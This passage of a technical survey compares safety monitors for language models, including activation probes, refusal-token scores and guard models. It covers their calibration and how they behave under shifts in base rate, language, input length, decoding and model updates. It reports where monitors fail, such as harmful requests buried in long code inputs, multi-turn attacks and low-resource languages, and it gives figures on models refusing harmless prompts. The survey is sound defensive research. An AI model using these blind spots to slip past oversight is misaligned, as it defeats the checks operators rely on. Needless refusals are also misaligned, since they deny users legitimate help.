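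| Added computation | Almost none | A second pass | A pass through another model | Almost none |
| Ranking | Good for refusals, weaker for harm | Good if the model is large | Good if its policy matches the operator's | Best on familiar traffic, less reliable elsewhere |
| Calibration | Not a probability of harm | Often overconfident | Varies widely between datasets | Good after fitting, but can drift |
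| Errors | Those of the served model | Partly shared with the served model | Most likely to be different | Partly shared with the served model |

### Three kinds of monitor on the same data

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes, prompted models and fine-tuned models on the same conversations. The monitors had to recognise high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful requests. It includes, for example, a patient asking about a dangerous symptom.

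GPT-4o wrote roughly 8,000 training examples. The test conversations came from six other collections, including medical notes, mental health posts and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-4o labelled these too. The researchers dropped the ambiguous ones and balanced each test set between high and low stakes.

The main probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The design they chose, an attention probe, learns two sets of weights, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{q}$:

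$$s = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_t)\Big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{a}_t}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{a}_u}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The weights $\mathbf{v}$ measure how high-stakes each token looks, $\mathbf{q}$ sets how much each token counts, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The prompted monitors were Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each given the conversation and an instruction to classify it. The researchers computed the likelihoods of two possible answers, one for high stakes and one for low, and applied a softmax to them. This label-token score produced a classification even when the model would have refused to answer, which was common on these datasets. For the fine-tuned monitors, the researchers replaced the output layer of models with up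 to 12 billion parameters and trained each whole model on the examples used to train the probes.

The 70B probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the test sets, lower than both figures the paper gives for the prompted 70B model (0.929 and 0.970). For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.887, which falls between the paper's two figures for the prompted model (0.877 and 0.916), so it's unclear which was better. Letting the models reason before the verdict raised Gemma 3 12B from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B from 0.970 to 0.928, so it didn't reliably help.

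The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and the monitor would catch 55, each with 99 false alarms.

The million-fold reduction in computation mentioned earlier compares an attention probe, which needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, with an 8B monitor, which needs about 16 billion. A 70B monitor needs 140 billion, more than eight million times as many as the probe.

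The prompted 70B model needs a full second pass over the conversation, even though it is the same model being monitored. An operator could avoid most of that second pass by putting the question after the conversation and reusing the earlier computation. McKenzie and colleagues mention this option but do not test how it affects accuracy.

None of the monitors was well calibrated overall. The probes' scores were mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's labels, and their calibration was worst on the mental health posts and a small set of medical dialogues. A probe score of 0.5 therefore did not mark the most uncertain cases, so the researchers used the median score instead. Most of the prompted and fine-tuned models were also poorly calibrated.

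The mental health posts were also where the probes ranked worst against the other monitors, and the researchers could not explain why. On the red-teaming prompts, the probes beat every other monitor except the prompted 70B model.

These results apply to probes trained only on synthetic text. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target dataset improved the probes significantly, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70B model. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned models the same extra examples, so a separate classifier might have improved as much.

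### Two scores from the same judge

*Auditing the Judge* offers a cleaner comparison, because both scores come from the same pass through the same model. Three open models solved maths problems from two datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and then judged their own answers. One score was the rescaled probability of "yes, this is correct", and the other came from a probe that read the model's activations at the position where the verdict would appear.

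To build the probe, the researchers measured how well each attention head separated right from wrong answers in the training data. They then trained a small neural network on the outputs of the best 32 heads five times and averaged the results. The table shows how well each score identified wrong answers, including the share it caught when the operator could review only 5% of all answers.

| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | AUROC: probe | AUROC: yes/no | Caught at 5% review: probe | Caught at 5% review: yes/no |
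|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.879 | 0.848 | 48.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.858 | 0.873 | 40.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.813 | 0.697 | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.914 | 0.822 | 25.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.888 | 0.848 | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.865 | 0.696 | 10.1% | 8.0% |

The percentages in the last row are low because half of all answers are wrong, so reviewing 5% of answers can catch at most about 10% of the errors. The probe reached that limit, which means almost every answer it flagged for review was wrong, compared with about 79% of those flagged by the yes/no score.

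Qwen2.5 on GSM8K shows why AUROC isn't enough for choosing a monitor. The two scores had statistically indistinguishable AUROCs, but with 66 reviews to spend, the probe found 43 of the 107 wrong answers and the yes/no score found 33. *Auditing the Judge* proves an identity that explains how this can happen:

$$\int_0^1 R_m\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

$R_m$ is the share of errors caught by reviewing the riskiest fraction $m$ of answers, and $\pi$ is the overall error rate. For a given error rate, AUROC therefore depends on the average of $R_m$ over all values of $m$, so the share caught by reviewing 80% of answers counts as much as the share caught by reviewing 5%.

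The probe's advantage was smaller when the researchers used the scores to choose which problems got extra computation. They sent the 10% of GSM8K problems with the lowest scores to a majority vote over five new solutions. For Llama, whose yes/no score was weak, accuracy was 1.22 percentage points higher with the probe than with the yes/no score. For Gemma, there was no difference. A score that is good for detecting wrong answers may not be as useful for detecting which of them a second attempt would fix.

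The probes' AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27 on the dataset they weren't trained on, and the yes/no score, which needs no training, beat them in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and the maximum reply length changed along with the dataset, so it's unclear which change caused the drop. In one case, a Llama probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.595 on MATH, compared with 0.696 for the yes/no score and 0.771 for a simple classifier based on surface features such as solution length and number of digits.

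The probe also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the yes/no score used no labels. The researchers point out that a fairer test would use the same labels to train a classifier on the yes/no score and other output features. They also studied mathematical errors, and a model may judge its own algebra better or worse than it judges harm.

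### Why activations can hold more than the output

In most language models, the logits come from multiplying the last layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ by a large matrix with one row $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each token. The log-odds of a label-token score are then:

$$z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = (\mathbf{w}_{\text{yes}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{no}})\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

The label-token score has the same form as a simple linear probe, but its weights come from the model's vocabulary, which the developer trained to predict text, while a probe's weights come from labelled examples of what the operator wants to detect. If the model represents danger along a direction that barely affects the choice between "yes" and "no", the label-token score will miss it, but a probe can find it.

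Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 activations into about 128,000 logits, so someone with all the logits could in principle recover nearly everything in the last layer. Most of the information loss comes from looking at only a few tokens, which helps explain why Lee and colleagues got better results from 500 tokens than from refusal words alone.

Probes can also read earlier layers, although this may not matter much for safety. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, tested a probe that scores replies as the model writes them. Its AUROC for detecting unsafe replies was 0.965 when it read only the final layer and 0.968 when it read three layers. The gain was larger for detecting made-up facts, where AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.796.

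Reading more than one position seems to matter more. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that used only the last token consistently did poorly, probably because the evidence was spread over the whole conversation. A refusal score also comes from a single position. *Speculative Probing* (2026) likewise found that last-token probes are not always enough. Its monitor reuses computation from the draft head, a small component that some servers use to predict the next few tokens, and adds a few trained input positions to collect evidence from the text.

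### What a probe may learn instead

A probe has thousands of weights, and many different combinations of weights can separate the same training examples. The probes in *Auditing the Judge* had between 4,096 and 8,192 inputs, and in some settings only a few hundred wrong answers in their training data. Nothing in the training ensures that a probe detects the feature the operator cares about rather than one that happens to correlate with it in the data.

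McKenzie and colleagues found some simple failures of this kind. Their probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". They had already filtered the training data to remove examples that could be classified by a few words alone. SingProbe's developers tried to prevent such shortcuts by generating pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic with similar vocabulary.

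A probe can also learn to predict what the model judges to be true instead of what is true. The two usually agree, so testing on ordinary data won't show which one the probe learned. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built cases where a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Activation directions meant to represent correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. If safety probes behave the same way, they will tend to fail on requests the model misjudges, so adding one to a label-token score will help less than expected.

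*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes and guard models, shows how much a probe's performance depends on its fit to the served model. One method, fitted to each served model's activations with only ten pairs of examples, had an AUROC between 0.948 and 0.962. A ready-made probe with 14 million parameters, used without refitting, scored 0.697. An 8B language model with no special training scored 0.912, slightly above Qwen3Guard (0.908) and well above Llama Guard 3 1B (0.749). An operator without time to fit a probe may therefore do better by prompting a general model than by using a ready-made probe.

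### Are probes better calibrated?

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to give calibrated estimates of the chance that a judge's verdict was right. The judges compared two replies, reasoning in writing before they chose one. The probe read the judge's activations at the last token, and the researchers trained it to minimise the Brier score. They compared the probe with asking the judge to state its confidence, and with running the judge ten times and counting votes.

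The table shows the expected calibration error for two of the judges. The probes were trained on data similar to that in the first column, but not on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge and method | Familiar data | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Llama 70B, ten votes | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Llama 70B, probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
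| Qwen 32B, stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B, ten votes | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 32B, probe | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

The probes did best on familiar data and on the difficult JudgeBench. On the easier RewardBench, they were underconfident and usually did worse than the other methods. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are right so often on RewardBench that their usual overconfidence happens to match their accuracy. They consider a cautious probe preferable where mistakes have serious consequences. But if a monitor used such a probe, an operator who escalated every uncertain verdict would check many that were already correct.

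A probe could be well calibrated but still poor at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the Llama 70B probe had an ECE of 0.077 but an AUROC of 0.58, and the Llama 8B probe had an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to guessing. These probes learned mostly about a judge's overall accuracy and much less about which verdicts are wrong.

The probe ranked verdicts better than token probabilities did on all seven judges. Its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for the highest-probability score. Token probabilities were not among the main calibration baselines. Since these judges reason before they answer, the weak result for token probabilities fits the earlier finding that the final label only records a decision the model has already made.

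Another output score, called energy, did surprisingly well on two of the judges. It uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator, $\sum_j e^{z_j}$. This sum can't be recovered from the probabilities, so energy can't be computed from the log-probabilities that an API returns. For gpt-oss-20b, energy had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the probe and 0.44 for the highest-probability score. On five other judges it was close to chance, so an operator with raw logits could test it but shouldn't count on it.

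For safety labels, the best calibration figures come from *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They trained linear probes to recognise prompts that three small models should refuse, then applied Platt scaling using 175 labelled prompts. On 800 test prompts, the probes had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, an ECE between 0.05 and 0.07, and a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.07. Training used only 1,188 prompts, and probes trained on a tenth of them still had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96.

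Those ECE figures are lower than the average for any guard model that Lek and colleagues tested. However, unlike the guards, the probes had a correction fitted on labelled prompts. Chang and colleagues did not apply the same correction to a label-token score, so it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from reading activations.

### Probes that run while the model writes

Many replies become unsafe after the refusal score is computed. A guard model or a probe can keep checking the reply as it grows, and the probe doesn't need a second model. With *Undercurrent*, for example, a probe can check every new token, and the server can continue, flag or stop the reply based on the result.

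SingProbe is an open system of this type, with versions for 29 models. At each token, it reads activations from three layers and gives scores for the type of request, the safety of the reply so far and the risk of made-up facts. It added less than 0.5% to the time between tokens. Anthropic has a similar system in Constitutional Classifiers++.

Training a monitor for unfinished replies is difficult because most datasets label only the whole reply. If every token of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, the probe learns to flag harmless opening sentences. SingProbe gives more weight to tokens the probe already scores as risky. These are usually the harmful parts of an unsafe reply, so the harmless opening has little influence on training. In a safe reply, high scores are false alarms, and the extra weight trains the probe to lower them. Early in training, when the scores are mostly noise, all tokens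 count equally.

The next table compares average F1 scores on six sets of prompts and eight sets of finished replies. The probes read the activations of the served models, Ling 3.0 tiny and Ling 3.0 flash.

| Monitor | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| SingProbe on Ling 3.0 flash | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| SingProbe on Ling 3.0 tiny | 0.856 | 0.851 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.871 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.842 | 0.860 |
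| GPT-5.1 | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.799 | 0.770 |

SingProbe matched the best separate guards while using a tiny fraction of their compute. The comparison may slightly overstate its performance, because its training data included the official training portions of public safety benchmarks. Its prompt scores are averages over a reply of up to 512 tokens, so they aren't available before the model replies.

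Results were less consistent when the models wrote their own replies. These replies had no existing labels, so the developers scored each monitor against the majority vote of three others. SingProbe had the highest F1 of the four monitors on Ling 3.0 flash (0.645) but the lowest on the smaller Ling 3.0 tiny (0.473). A probe can use only what the served model represents internally, so a weak model may need a separate guard more than a strong one does.

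SingProbe's score also gives some indication of whether a reply that starts safely will become unsafe. The developers took 500 requests, each with a safe opening to the reply, and had the model complete each reply eight times. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. ProbGuard predicts this kind of risk from token probabilities, but nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same replies.

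### Do the signals make different mistakes?

Two monitors are worth combining only if each catches some harmful requests that the other misses. Suppose a probe misses 20% of harmful requests and a label-token score misses 30%. If their errors are independent, 6% of harmful requests get past both. If the label-token score also misses every request the probe misses, 20% get past both, and adding the score to the probe catches nothing more.

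McKenzie and colleagues found signs that probes and language models differ in useful ways. For most pairs they tried, averaging a probe's score with a language model's score worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. However, a poor second monitor can make the results much worse, as adding the prompted Gemma 3 1B did.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared the weights of a probe for harmful replies with the direction in the activations that controls refusal. In six of seven models, their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The paper concludes that the probe detects harm separately from refusal. That is plausible, but the low similarity is limited evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Perpendicular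 directions can also carry correlated signals if activations along them tend to occur in the same texts. A count of shared errors would be better evidence.

A probe should also be compared with the served model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many benign prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts the monitor caught. At this false alarm rate, monitors that used activations caught no more harmful prompts than the model refused.

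This is a serious challenge to the case for probes, but comparing totals can hide which requests each method catches. In the earlier example, a model refuses 63 of 100 harmful requests and answers 37. A probe that flags 50 of the refused requests and 11 of the answered ones catches 61, slightly fewer than the refusals alone. But the model was about to answer those 11, and a refusal score would have missed them. An operator who wants to prevent unsafe replies should count only such requests.

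RISA uses a probe in this way. The served model first writes its reply, and a text detector checks whether it is a refusal. The system then scores the prompt, using a fixed score for prompts that match a few obvious patterns and the probe for all others. If the model answered a prompt with a high score, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. If the model refused a prompt with a low score, the system asks it to try again with safety guidance. In all other cases, the system keeps the first reply, including when the prompt's activations are too far from the training data for the probe to be reliable.

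| Served model | Harmful prompts refused, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68% → 90% | 26% → 24% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% → 98% | 4% → 8% | 4% → 14% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77% → 95% | 55% → 46% | 7% → 13% |

On HarmBench, the probe triggered a refusal for at least 96% of the harmful prompts that the models had answered. The refusal score is least useful for these prompts, so the two signals complement each other well here.

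RISA was much worse at recognising unnecessary refusals. When a model had refused a harmless prompt, RISA had the model try again in 42% to 79% of cases on OR-Bench, and in at most 30% on XSTest, which had few such cases. When a model had answered a harmless prompt, RISA correctly left the answer alone at least 88% of the time. The probe therefore seems to misjudge the same harmless prompts that the model does. Even when the probe was right, the model sometimes refused again on its second attempt.

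RISA can compare its probe score with its text detector's output only after the model has replied. An operator could compare earlier by replacing the text detector with the refusal probability at the first token, and hold back any request with a high probe score and a low refusal probability. Chang and colleagues did not test this version. It would avoid generating answers that the system later discards, but it would depend on the first token predicting the rest of the reply.

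## What happens to the scores when the traffic or the model changes?

An operator fits a monitor on one sample of traffic and then runs it on another. Five kinds of change can make its scores wrong, and they need different repairs.

| Change | Example | Effect on a score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | One request in 1,000 is harmful, compared with one in two in the test data | The order holds, but the probabilities are wrong |
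| Topic or language | More users write in Swahili | Scores move up or down, and the order can get worse |
| Length | A harmful request sits inside a million tokens of code | The monitor may dilute or miss the evidence |
| Decoding settings | The temperature goes from 1 to 2 | A score from raw logits stays the same, but the model refuses less often |
| Served model | An update opens refusals with different words | The refusal score can collapse, and probes need retraining |

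### When harmful requests are rarer than in the test data

Many safety test sets are about half harmful, while live traffic is mostly harmless. A score that was calibrated on the test set is then far too high. To correct it, the operator multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

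Here $p$ is the old score, $p'$ is the corrected score, and $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9. The prior odds are 1 on balanced data and 1/999 if one request in a thousand is harmful. The new odds are therefore 9/999, which gives a corrected score of about 0.009. A request in this traffic would need an original score of 0.9999 to have a 90% chance of being harmful.

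The correction does not change the order of the requests or the false positive and false negative rates. But when harmful requests are rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 1% of safe ones, about 99% of its alarms are correct when half the requests are harmful. When one request in a thousand is harmful, it raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones per 100,000 requests.

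This correction requires the original scores to be calibrated. It also assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) states that assumption formally. It fails if attackers start making a new kind of request, or if the harmless half of the test set consists of prompts chosen to look dangerous. In the second case, the corrected score would be too low, because ordinary requests rarely score as high as those prompts.

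A change in the base rate of harmful items also changes the expected calibration error (ECE). *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and guards on seven English datasets, each about half harmful. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.37 overall, 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.13 overall, 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on harmless ones. On traffic that is nearly all harmless, each model's ECE would approach its figure for harmless items, and the gap between the two models would grow from 0.24 to nearly 0.67. Fitting one temperature per model cut the errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but Hu fitted it on one half of a pool of items and tested it on the other, so the result doesn't show whether the correction holds when the traffic changes.

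The best choice of monitor can change as well. Hu measures cost as

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + \pi\lambda\,\text{FNR}$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With equal costs and half the items harmful, Qwen2.5 32B has a cost of 0.14 and OLMo 2 7B has 0.32. With 5% harmful, OLMo is ahead at 0.12 to 0.18, because it rarely flags anything. However, a monitor that never flags anything would cost only 0.05, so treating the two errors as equally costly makes little sense when harm is rare.

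The operator usually doesn't know the new base rate. One method estimates it from unlabelled traffic. It starts with a guess, uses it to correct every score, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) cites experiments in which this method, applied to calibrated scores, beat retraining the classifier with reweighted examples. Zhang and colleagues propose a variant that needs a weaker form of calibration, which did better on two standard datasets of small images.

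Rare harm makes such estimates fragile. A simpler method uses the share of requests flagged, $f$, and the monitor's known error rates:

$$\pi = \frac{f - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

TPR is the share of harmful requests that the monitor catches. With the monitor above, $f$ is 1.08% and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. If the false positive rate has risen to 1.5% without the operator noticing, $f$ becomes 1.58% and the formula gives 0.73%, about seven times the true value.

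### New topics

An operator can instead assume that the mix of texts changes but the right label for any given text stays the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language-model judges, explains that the operator can then reweight old labelled examples to match the new mix, provided the old data cover the new kinds of text.

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested label-token scores across two benchmarks. Seven models that read images and text answered "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe, and the score was the rescaled probability of "U". They wrote 15 versions of the question and used labelled images from UnsafeBench to choose a wording, fit a correction and set a threshold for 5% false positives. They then applied all three unchanged to HoliSafe-Bench, where the models judge an image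 together with a user's query.

| Score, average of seven models | ECE, UnsafeBench | ECE, HoliSafe-Bench | False positives, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 wordings, uncorrected | 0.109 | 0.163 | 17.4% |
| One wording, corrected | 0.042 | 0.133 | 19.5% |
| Average of 15 wordings, corrected | 0.049 | 0.097 | 17.4% |

The base-rate formula wouldn't have fixed this. The share of unsafe inputs was 40% in the first benchmark's training data and 43% in the second benchmark, so the correction would have been tiny. A change in the base rate alone also wouldn't have altered the false positive rate, which more than tripled here. So if an operator's reviewers find that the monitor flags a larger share of safe requests than before, something other than the base rate has changed.

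On the new benchmark, the corrected scores from a single wording had an average log loss of 0.680, hardly better than the 0.685 from giving every input a score of 0.403. Averaging the scores from 15 wordings and then correcting them gave a lower log loss for six of the seven models, but required 15 times as many queries. For a typical input, the standard deviation of the scores across the 15 wordings was between 0.16 and 0.30. An operator who edits the monitor's question therefore also shifts the scores, even if the traffic stays the same. Weng and colleagues note that one paraphrase in Hu's tests changed false alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

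Resetting thresholds on labelled examples from the new traffic can restore the false positive rate without restoring detection. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved detectors between two datasets with a target of 5% false positives. With the old thresholds, the false positive rate averaged 35% for one model family and 34% for the other. Resetting the thresholds on labelled data from the new dataset lowered these rates to 5.0% and 4.7%, but the detectors then caught only 13% and 7% of unsafe cases. Even the best possible thresholds would have caught hardly any more, because the scores ranked the new cases too poorly.

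### New languages

Models refuse harmful prompts much less often in languages that are rare on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three models the same kinds of harmful prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of them in high-resource languages such as English and Japanese, and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Khmer. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate fell the most, from 85.6% to 28.8%. The study did not measure token probabilities, but a refusal score that predicts refusals accurately would also have to be lower in low-resource languages.

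The activations still contained the missing information. Aziz and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored each prompt by how strongly its activations pointed along it. In most of the 23 languages, this score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so a threshold set on high-resource languages could be too high for them. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

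A guard model's scores can even fail to rank harmful text above harmless text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three guard models in eleven languages, with the Hindi written in Latin script. It used hateful statements without slurs and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it.

| Guard | AUROC: English | Arabic | Hindi | Hate missed: English | Arabic | Hindi |
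|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1% | 16% | 40% |

The larger guards were far better in English but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi, even though PolyGuard's developers trained it on both. An AUROC of 0.54 is barely above chance, so no threshold would separate harmful from harmless sentences well. The test was hard for the guards because their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot, and because the harmless sentences were deliberately confusing. That may be why the guards' results in these languages look worse here than in the study by Aziz and colleagues.

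In the same study, an older kind of toxicity classifier gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a single threshold of 0.5, the system can flag a harmless sentence because of the language it is written in.

Translation also affects guards that check the actions of AI agents. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) translated requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. This changed up to 12.1% of a guard's verdicts, and false positives or detections changed significantly in 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. Some guards blocked harmless steps that they had allowed in English.

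*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), however, found that English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 of 61 model configurations, depending on how the analysis was set up. An operator therefore has to measure each language separately. These language results cover refusals, ranking and verdicts, not calibration error, so an operator can't use them to estimate how far off a score of 0.8 would be in Swahili.

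### Longer conversations: the Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a monitor under changing traffic, using probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. From the input alone, the probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had about 3,200 examples, almost all of them short. The test sets included conversations that turned malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks hidden in long inputs. To make the long inputs, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

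They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted error, and used the same weights to compare monitors on the test sets. The published test figures match this formula:

$$E = \frac{50a + 2b + 5m}{57}$$

Here $a$ is the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, $b$ the average false positive rate on harmless questions about security, and $m$ the average miss rate over the five sets of attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, these were 0.5%, 16.9% and 11.5%, which gives an error of 2.04%. One extra percentage point in $a$ raises the error as much as ten extra points in $m$. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, but they also make bad monitors look good. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have an error of only 8.8%.

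| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
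| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages over all tokens. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token input are harmful, they make up about 0.01% of the average. An attention probe can give those tokens more weight, but the other tokens still dilute them.

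The rolling-window design limits the dilution. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} w_j}$$

$v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $w_j$ is its attention weight. Taking the maximum prevents harmless text elsewhere from lowering the score. But when the maximum covers a million tokens, any one of them can produce a falsely high score. One probe that took the highest single token for each of 20 attention heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

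Training on long inputs also solved the problem with length but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, found a comparable design after about 2,500 attempts. None of the designs solved the multi-turn attacks. On public datasets whose test texts resembled the training texts, the standard attention probe did as well as any other design, so a test on familiar data would have missed the problem with length.

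The researchers also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system clears a request below the lower threshold, flags one above the upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either monitor alone. Sending many more made the error rise again, presumably because Flash got some cases wrong that the probe had got right. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, so 8% is only a rough estimate of the best share to send.

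A cascade helps with changed traffic only if the difficult cases score in the middle band. The mean linear probe would probably have given most long attacks a low score, so the system would have cleared them without running the language model.

The study provides little evidence about label-token scores, because the researchers used the language models' written answers and not their token probabilities. Flash Lite's 55% miss rate on long attacks could mean that it didn't detect the harmful request at all, or that its probability of "harmful" rose but stayed below one half. A lower threshold would have helped in the second case, but a written verdict has no threshold to adjust. Only the token probabilities could have shown which case it was.

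### Decoding settings

Raising the temperature makes refusals less certain, but operators who keep it at or below 1 have little to worry about. If the only possible openings are "Sorry" and "Sure", a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a 99% chance of refusing becomes 91%. The results of Howard and colleagues are consistent with this. On one set of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused when it always picked the most likely token, 99.7% of sampled replies were still refusals at a temperature of 1, 98.6% at 1.5 and 92.0% at 2. The lowest refusal rate at a temperature of 2 was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8 27B.

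Samplers usually exclude unlikely tokens, and the rule they use affects the output at high temperatures. With its default rule, Llama wrote garbled text in 70.5% of replies at a temperature of 1.5 and in nearly all of them at 2, so the researchers gave it a different rule.

On refused prompts, 43% of Qwen2.5 7B's samples at a temperature of 2 departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of these matched no known refusal phrase, and the rest used different refusal wording. A monitor that searches the sampled text for refusals would therefore undercount them.

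Howard and colleagues' remedy avoids much of this. Their system sends the most likely reply if it begins as a refusal, and otherwise samples a new one at the chosen temperature. This raised the share of refusals kept at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3% on average. It added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other requests.

### An updated served model

Updating the served model directly affects a refusal score, because the score is computed from that model's own token probabilities. Suppose a model that used to open refusals with "I'm sorry" now opens them with "That isn't something I can help with". A score built on "I" and "Sorry" drops almost to zero, although the model refuses the same requests. An activation probe has a similar problem, because its weights now multiply activations that may represent something else. A separate guard doesn't change, but its calibration depends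 on which model wrote the replies it reads.

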